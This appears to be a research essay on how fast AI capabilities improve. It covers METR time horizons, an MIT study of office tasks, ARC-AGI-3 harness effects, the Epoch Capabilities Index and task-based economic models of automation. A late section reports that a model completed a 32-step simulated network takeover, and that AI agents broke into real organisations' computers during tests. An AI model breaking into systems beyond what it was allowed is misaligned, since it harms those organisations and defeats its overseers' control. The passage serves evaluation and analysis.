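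The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate could still be affected if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

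Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their progress in those two years was probably less impressive than the horizons suggest. The easier range can't explain the growth since then, which has all been beyond 30 minutes.

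### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The other data set covers a much wider range of work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks where a language model might save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time, about 63 per cent of the list. They then used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do the task.

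Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits, and Mertens and colleagues counted scores of 7 or higher as successes.

The July 2026 version draws on more than 60,000 ratings of answers to over 6,000 tasks. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Longer tasks were only a little harder. In the second quarter of 2024, the fitted curve gave a success rate of 67 per cent on six-minute tasks and 44 per cent on five-day tasks.

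The slope of the curve is the change in the log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times longer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 0 at 50 per cent and about 1.4 at 80 per cent. The slope was −0.31 in the first version of the study, published in April 2026 with about 17,000 ratings, and is −0.27 in the July version. With a slope of −0.27, a model that succeeds at 60 per cent of tasks of one length succeeds at about 53 per cent of tasks ten times as long.

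The larger sample also made different kinds of work look more alike. In the April data, task length clearly mattered in about a quarter of job families (groups such as management or sales), with slopes that ranged from −0.25 to −0.93. In the July data, the slopes for families where length clearly mattered ranged only from −0.14 to −0.39. Success rates still varied, from about 50 per cent for legal tasks to 69 per cent for installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covered only the written part of the work.

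Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The July slopes for models released before and after the start of 2025 are almost identical, at about −0.27 and −0.28, as they were in April. Larger models had a greater advantage over smaller ones on short tasks than on long ones. Models with more than 100 billion parameters had a slope of −0.32, against −0.23 for smaller ones (in April, −0.36 and −0.26). In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Mertens compares the overall pattern to standing on a beach and seeing "the water rising around everyone, step by step".

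### A steep curve and a flat one

METR originally gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. These two points imply a slope of about −1.35, five times as steep as the MIT slope. The table below is calculated from the published figures. Its last row assumes that METR's horizons double every 131 days and that the log-odds of success on the office tasks rise by 0.41 a year, Mertens and colleagues' estimate for the best models.

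| | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 (slope −1.35) | MIT's curve, July version (slope −0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks ten times longer than those done 60% of the time | 28% | 53% |
| 50% horizon as a multiple of the 80% horizon | 11 | more than 100,000 |
| Success on a task now done 20% of the time, after horizons lengthen a hundredfold | 79% | 30% |
| Time for a task to go from 20% to 80% success | 2.4 years | 6.7 years |

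With the April slope of −0.31, the 30 per cent in the third row would be 32 per cent.

The third row makes the difference look larger than it is. On a flat curve, where success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task the best models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months (3.8 in the April version), faster than in METR's data. But the success rate on any given task rises more slowly, so they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

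Horizons from the MIT and METR curves can't sensibly be compared. The MIT estimates for the best models of August 2025 imply a 50 per cent horizon of well over 1,000 hours, far longer than any task in the survey, and an 80 per cent horizon of two or three minutes. METR's 50 per cent horizon for GPT-5, which came out that month, was about three and a half hours.

The last row gives a fairer comparison. On the steep curve, AI takes about two and a half years to go from usually failing a task to usually doing it well, or 20 months if horizons double every 89 days. Developers would release several models in that time, so METR's data support fast, continuous change rather than a discontinuity.

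METR's curves also vary in steepness. The six recent models in Metavert's table have slopes between about −1.4 and −2.2, while Mertens and colleagues got −1.08 when they reanalysed METR's older data for many models together. With a slope of −1.08, a hundredfold longer horizon would raise the success rate on a task from 20 to 68 per cent. Even the shallowest of these slopes is four times as steep as MIT's.

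### Why the curves differ

Subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain the gap between METR's slope and MIT's. METR tests mainly software work, while most of MIT's tasks come from other jobs, but the computer and mathematical jobs in MIT's sample have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the sample's average. Very short tasks also explain little of the gap. METR includes tasks that take a person seconds and MIT doesn't, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

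The way MIT selected and wrote its tasks probably matters more. MIT gave the models only tasks that GPT-4 had rated suitable for a language model and GPT-5 had rated possible to complete in text, with everything they needed in the prompt. Much of a long job is finding things out and dealing with problems. For example, a manager might need a week to plan a training course because she has to interview twenty employees first. If the prompt already contains their answers, the model only has to write the plan, but the task still counts as a week long.

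Long tasks in the two collections may also differ in how much each step depends on the one before. METR's typical long task is fixing a complex program, where each repair reveals a new problem. In a chain of steps where any mistake ruins the result, the 50 per cent horizon would be about three times the 80 per cent horizon. For recent models on METR's tasks, it is four to eleven times as long, so those tasks behave somewhat like chains. The ratio for MIT's tasks is more than 100,000, far higher than a chain would produce.

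Mertens and colleagues use a model in which the slope depends on how fast the number of critical steps grows as tasks get longer. A critical step is one where a mistake makes the whole task fail. If a METR task that is ten times longer has ten times as many critical steps, and the two sets of tasks are otherwise alike, then MIT's slope implies that a forty-hour office task has only about 1.8 times as many as a four-hour one.

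Scoring errors may also flatten MIT's curve. METR's programs check whether the software works, whereas a person reading a plausible 700-word plan can miss a serious flaw or reject a good answer. Random errors like these make every success rate look closer to 50 per cent. But if raters were equally likely to accept a bad answer and reject a good one, they would have to be wrong about three times in eight to explain the whole difference between a slope of −1.08 and one of −0.27. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference.

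Smaller errors of both kinds could still account for part of the gap. A more serious problem is that raters may be more lenient with long tasks because the answers are harder to check. That would flatten the curve even if they judged short tasks perfectly, and repeating the survey with more people would not correct it. A better test would be to give some long tasks to people with time to do them in full, then compare their verdicts with the original ratings.

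### Which tasks belong together?

AI could also master work in groups that have little to do with how long the tasks take. In November 2026 METR published a new set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

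One likely reason is how models are trained. Developers can have a model try coding and mathematics problems repeatedly and reward it for correct answers, because a computer can check its work. It takes longer to check whether a new line of research was worth pursuing. AI may therefore master checkable tasks of every length before tasks that need judgement.

Different fields may also reach the same level years apart, even if they improve at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in two fields both double every 131 days and one horizon is a hundred times longer, the field with the shorter horizon is about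 two years and five months behind.

Even when the curve is perfectly flat, AI can master each task abruptly, because sudden gains on many separate tasks can average out to a smooth rise. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of about two hours and always failed at others, which suggests that this happens in practice.

Mertens and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. But a job family contains many different tasks. Their survey has at most two examples of each task, with answers from five models to each example, which is too little to follow a single task over time. The evidence for gradual change is therefore good for broad kinds of office work but weak for any one task. A translator or copy editor whose income depends on one or two tasks could still be unprepared for a change that hardly affects the average.

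Evidence from companies' own use of AI also challenges the horizon trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks while real work is much messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

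### The last few per cent

If the curve is flat and the log-odds of success keep rising by 0.41 a year, the pace MIT measured, AI will take a long time to reach near-perfect reliability. Going from 50 to 60 per cent success on a task would take about a year, but going from 90 to 99 per cent would take almost six years, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent nearly six more. At the pace implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.5, each of those last two steps would take about two years.

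Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will produce a minimally acceptable answer 88 to 97 per cent of the time on most of the tasks they study. (The April version projected 80 to 95 per cent by 2029.) For answers better than an average worker's, they project 78 to 91 per cent. They treat these figures as an upper bound, because spending on computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has. By 2035, models might almost always produce answers of average quality.

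Even at a 95 per cent success rate, one answer in twenty is not good enough, and someone has to find it. For this reason, *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the study, objects to optimistic accounts of the results and stresses that wide automation may be some way off where errors have serious consequences. In Murray's article, Mertens also warns against reading a success rate as the share of tasks that firms could automate today. The models in the study received all the information they needed, which an employer might find hard to collect or not be allowed to share.

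If the projection is right, people will spend years checking work that AI mostly does well, which would make a sudden final break unlikely. But the study's evidence is weakest for high success rates. The curve's estimates for the best models in early 2024 were mostly between 44 and 67 per cent, and curves that agree in that range can differ greatly near 99 per cent. Mertens and colleagues tried one other type of curve and got similar projections. Rating errors are another problem, because if raters wrongly reject one good answer in twenty, even a flawless model would never score above 95 per cent.

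Progress may also have sped up since the models in the survey came out. The newest date from August 2025, and METR's estimates of the longest horizon more than tripled in the next six months. A method that let models catch most of their own mistakes could raise success on tasks of every length at once, and the earlier ratings would have shown no sign of it.

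## Where do people still lead, and how quickly have such leads been lost?

Newer models have overtaken people in several areas since MIT's survey. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick asked in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 already counted as AGI, and answered "almost". He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs taken as a whole. People's leads are safest in those areas, but people also still lead at some computer tasks.

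### What people still do better

Robots can now do some factory work reliably. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But this is a narrow job, and a robot that fails on one part in 25 still needs somebody nearby. General models are also getting better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 27.6 per cent. Neither result includes a score for people, and a simulation leaves out most of what makes a kitchen or a building site difficult.

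AI still often fails to finish long computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI can carry out whole office workflows, which may involve several programs and specialised software. It has 108 tasks, and a person needs about 1.6 hours for the median one, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Binary accuracy counts only tasks completed in full, while partial accuracy gives credit for each part. An AI that did nine-tenths of every task would score 90 per cent on partial accuracy and zero on binary accuracy.

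OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and 65.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed at most 72.6 per cent of the tasks in full, whether or not OpenAI gave partial credit, because partial credit can only raise a score. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the human median.

People also still lead in research that needs judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so no model could have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have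 been hard to please because they had spent months on the same questions. Still, METR's staff were similarly disappointed when they asked models to design new tests.

Fable 5.2 seems to have narrowed this gap. Mollick asked it to find an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research, get the data and write a paper. The model estimated that company registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same proportion when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model had added an analysis in response to every criticism without cutting anything.

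Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper and thinks it would have taken people months. But nobody has fully checked the results, and careful checking would use up part of the time saved.

Fable 5.2 was also poor at noticing faults in its own work. When Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it produced an accurate but joyless website, and then a children's game. It could fix each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a related weakness in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

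Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including their successors, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

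It is hard to say how long these leads in judgement will last, because few people have been measuring them for long. Leads that AI has already overcome on standard tests are better documented.

### From half a per cent to 63 in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, after checking that people could solve every game. The best AI score at the time was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

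The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. In its best setup, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. People lost their lead in efficiency less than six months after the launch, although ARC Prize had expected them to keep it even after AI learned to finish the games.

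Astra's jump is small by AI Impacts' method, although ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". The best score rose by about 30 points in the four months to July. At that rate, the next 32 points would have taken a little over four months, but they took about six weeks, so Astra arrived roughly three months early. The trend is weak evidence because it has only two earlier data points.

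AI scores on other tests have risen at very different speeds. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to challenge professional researchers. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

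Progress has been slower on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions from many academic subjects. Leading models scored below 10 per cent when it came out in January 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored Fable 5 at 53 per cent in June 2026, more than seven points ahead of the next model. That same month, Fable 5 nearly mastered a newer set of research mathematics problems that Anthropic's models had failed to solve half a year before.

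The same thing happens within the ARC-AGI series. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the first of the series to use interactive games instead of fixed puzzles. Researchers build a harder test when models approach the top of the old one, so on current tests AI nearly always seems to start with very low scores and improve very fast.

### What changes a score besides the model

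A test score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to a model, carries out its choices and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit in its memory. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

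The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 34 points less with the Standard harness and maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

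Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra in eight weeks. About 55 of the 92 points therefore came from the new model, and the other 37 from the change of harness.

It seems fair to count those 37 points, since people playing the games can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize still has a reason to keep the Standard harness, which tests every company's model under the same conditions. The case is also a small example of the uneven skills argument. Sol could already reason well enough to solve many more levels, and a change to its memory let it do so immediately, with no further training.

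Harnesses also affect computer-use tests. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets its agent type commands into the system, whereas most official OSWorld 2.0 results come from agents that use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. A higher score could mean the agent is better at the work or just has better tools.

A benchmark's problems may change between one score and the next. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new version of Tier 4 has 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of these, or 97.6 per cent. The progress is real, but the two scores come from different versions of the test, so they are not directly comparable.

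Developers can also train for a test. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a student for a college entrance exam. Keeping the problems secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still build thousands of similar games or puzzles for it to practise on. The model's score would then rise faster than its ability to do anything else.

### A steadier measure

One way to reduce these problems is to combine many tests. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which put 37 benchmarks on a single scale at one count. It uses a method that Ho and colleagues developed. Each model gets an ability, C, and each test gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, k. The expected score is

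score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI chooses the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce models' actual scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

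Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that had the highest ECI when they came out, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year. The table shows how far some record-setting models were from the line, with the gap converted into weeks of progress. For Astra, the line is projected forward, because the fitted data end with Fable 5.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date | Distance from trend |
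|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 6 weeks ahead |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | on the line |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | 8 weeks behind |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 6 weeks ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 6 weeks ahead |

The line is based on 13 models. Neither they nor Astra were more than about six weeks ahead of it. Astra's result looks similar on a second composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In September it scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place.

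Composite indexes also have to change their tests. Astra and Fable 5.1 scored 53 on version 4.3 of that index in September, and PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. By then the index had reached version 5, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure two months' progress.

Growth in the ECI did speed up once. Epoch AI calculated that the best score grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and linked this to reasoning models and to more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. But the first reasoning models came out five months later, so either the date is rough or something else helped. Epoch AI later compared reasoning models directly with non-reasoning models, and found that the latter improved by only 6 points a year.

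The first reasoning models also produced the nearest thing to a jump in the index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, about four points above the trend line for earlier models, or between seven and eight months of progress at their rate. That estimate is uncertain, and the bottom of its 90 per cent range is almost on the old line. The jump was tiny compared with AI Impacts' historical cases, but progress then continued at more than twice the old rate, as it often did after those larger jumps.

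It is less clear whether progress sped up in every field. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability, including METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, which both cover work that a computer can usually check. A similar acceleration in writing, management or scientific judgement would be harder to detect.

### How one test can jump while the index doesn't

The formula behind the ECI shows why steady progress can produce sudden gains on particular tests. If ability rises by 14 points a year, the score on a test with a steepness of 0.1 takes about three years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. The same rise takes one year at a steepness of 0.3 and less than four months at a steepness of 1.

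Scores on a test tend to rise steeply when its problems are about equally hard for AI, because a model that can solve one of them can soon solve most of the rest. That may be why scores rose so much faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, which selects problems of a similar level, than on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects. This also makes the most dramatic charts a biased sample. Reporters and researchers notice a test when its scores shoot up, and any large collection of tests will include a few like that at any time.

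Steepness can't explain everything about ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out two weeks apart in July 2026, and their ECI scores differ by only half a point, but on the Standard harness Opus 5 scored 30 per cent and Sol scored 8. If half a point of ECI added 22 percentage points, Astra, whose ECI score is another five points higher, should have scored almost 100 per cent instead of 62.7. Some of the difference between models must come from how each company trained its model, or from how well the model works with that harness.

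The ECI is good evidence that general ability on tests has not recently jumped, but it can't rule out a jump in power. If AI went from zero to full marks on one test out of 37, a simple average would rise by only 2.7 points. A change in one skill also has a limited effect on the ECI, although it isn't a simple average. If that skill were the last one for which a company needed people, the company would no longer need them, but the ECI would show only an ordinary month's progress.

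The index also can't include skills that nobody has turned into a test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores when Hong tried them on Epoch AI's own work, and neither was good enough to be an employee there. Lewis's criticism of graphs of AI progress also applies to the ECI, so part of its smoothness may come from its scale.

### An attack in 32 steps

The clearest recent case of steady gains producing a new ability is a simulated cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a 32-step simulation called The Last Ones, which runs from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts.

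The simplest measure of power here is whether AI can take over the network. Mythos Preview was the first AI to do so. AI Impacts would exclude this result because it is a first appearance, though the first complete attack matters much more than the partial ones before it.

The gain in ability behind it could have been small. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model that averages 16 steps has a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step. To finish three attempts in ten, it would need 96.3 per cent, only one percentage point more. This calculation is too simple, because it implies that Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five. The later steps are probably harder than the earlier ones, so Mythos Preview may have improved more than the calculation suggests.

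According to the news site TokenFeed, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Ten attempts are too few to show how much better the later version was. The first version's true success rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 per cent, and the later one's from 26 to 88 per cent.

People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview broke from the trend. UC Today noted that it was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the Institute's simpler security tasks, which test one skill at a time, but its behaviour over long sequences of actions seemed more significant. Discussing the same evaluation, Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* stressed that the model struggled with complex attacks. UC Today was comparing Mythos with other models, none of which had finished the attack,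 while Quinn was asking how much damage it could do. Quinn also reported that the Institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

The Institute's own results give some support to those who saw a break. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, found that recent models did better on cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. The model also succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no AI could complete before April 2025.

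The ECI can be used to check how far ahead Mythos Preview could have been in general ability. Epoch AI's table has no score for it, but does include Claude Fable 5, the public version of its successor. If Mythos Preview had already been as able as Fable 5 when Anthropic announced it in early April, two months before Fable 5 came out, it would have been only about 11 weeks of progress ahead of the line, though that would still be the largest lead in the table. It could have been further ahead in cybersecurity, which has only a limited effect on the index.

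In several incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests. This surprised the agents' developers, but a steady rise in ability alone could have produced the incidents. Someone who had followed the ECI closely would have known that models were improving at about the usual pace, but could not have told from it whether the first complete attack on the Institute's simulated network would come in April, six months earlier or a year later.

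## What happens to output when the last human tasks are automated?

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the simulated network attack show what a single AI system can do, but an economy's output depends on many tasks at once. Economists have a simple model of how output changes as machines take over more of these tasks. In this model, the last few tasks can matter enormously or not at all, depending on how much machine labour there is and what people do after machines take over their work.

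### Output as an average of many tasks

The model treats production as a set of tasks, such as growing wheat, driving lorries and drafting contracts. If a machine can do a task, its work simply adds to the work people do on that task. But extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. A hospital that buys ten times as many scanners but keeps the same surgeons will not treat ten times as many patients.

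The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the scarcest one determines output. If σ is between 0 and 1, every task is essential, so output stays finite even if all but one become infinitely plentiful. If σ is 1 or more, enough work on the plentiful tasks can make up for any shortage.

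Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces much of the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because output is then the harmonic mean of the work done on each task. This is also how to average speeds over equal distances. A driver who covers half the distance at 50 kilometres an hour and the other half instantly averages 100. Similarly, if the work done on half of all tasks becomes unlimited and nothing else changes, output only doubles. The speed-up formula for a single job is this same average, but in a whole economy people can also move to the tasks that machines can't do.

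### One unit of human labour and 99 of machine labour

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the best way to divide tasks between people and machines. His subject is AI research, but the algebra is the same for anything produced this way. Let L be the amount of human labour and X the amount of machine labour, in units that do equal amounts of work. Let α be the share of tasks that machines can do. If people do only the tasks that machines can't, then

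output = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, this becomes

output = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

The second column of the table gives the output from 1 unit of human labour and 99 units of machine labour. The other two columns each change one assumption.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with 99 units of machine labour | Output with unlimited machine labour | Output with 99 units if displaced workers stop working |
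|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 55 | 100 | 9 |
| 95% | 86 | 400 | 17 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit | 99 |

In the second column, automating the last 1 per cent of tasks adds nothing to output. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, people all work on the remaining tenth, so each human task gets ten times as much labour as at the start. At 99 per cent, each human task gets a hundred times as much, and so does each machine task. Since every task now gets the same amount of labour, automating the last few only rearranges the same 100 units. In general, further automation stops adding to output once machines can do a share X/(L + X) of the tasks.

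With unlimited machine labour, only the tasks still done by people limit output. If their share of all tasks is 1 − α, output can rise to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. When σ is 0.5, this ceiling is (1 − α)^(−2), so each halving of the human share quadruples it. When the human share reaches zero, there is no ceiling.

Real machine labour lies between 99 units and infinity. With 999 units, automating the last 1 per cent of tasks raises output by 8 per cent. With 9,999 units it doubles output, and with 999,999 it multiplies output about a hundredfold. So automating the last tasks makes a large difference only when machine labour is very abundant compared with human labour. Even then, if machines learn these tasks gradually, most of the proportional gain comes before the end. With 999,999 units, raising the automated share from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies output by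 about 50, and automating the last tenth of a per cent only doubles it.

The last column shows how much the result depends on people changing jobs. If displaced workers stop working instead of moving into the remaining tasks, those tasks stay scarce. Output with 99 per cent of tasks automated is then only 50, and automating the last 1 per cent nearly doubles it, even with just 99 units of machine labour. Translators can't become electricians in a month, and if machines take over tasks faster than people can retrain, output will be lower along the way and the gain at the end larger.

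Pay can change abruptly even when output doesn't. Suppose employers pay for each unit of human labour what one more unit would add to output. In the second column, pay starts at 1, rises to about 4 when machines can do half the tasks, and peaks at 30 when they can do 90 per cent. At 99 per cent, it is back to 1, the same as for a unit of machine labour. Between 90 and 99 per cent, output nearly doubles while pay falls by 97 per cent.

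The rising half of that path may already be visible in medicine. In his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job, so automating it makes the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for drivers if AI can take over every task in their job.

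### What automation has done since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use a fuller version of the model to study past automation. They try to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from having more workers or machines. This growth averaged 1.2 per cent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

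In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a person. If costs change smoothly, the switch happens when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have. They estimate that machines in American business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

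One estimate of automation's importance assumes that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth would then have been lost. Improving machines on the same tasks would soon have achieved little, because the tasks left to people would have limited output.

This result is evidence against a jump in output when the last task is automated, as long as machines reach human cost gradually. The uneven skills argument describes an exception. If a machine lacks only one skill needed to do a task at a hundredth of the human cost, the firm saves 99 per cent of the task's cost as soon as the machine gains that skill.

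The historical figures depend heavily on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked the tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. It estimated that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the smallest gap in improvement consistent with the data falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a webinar the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

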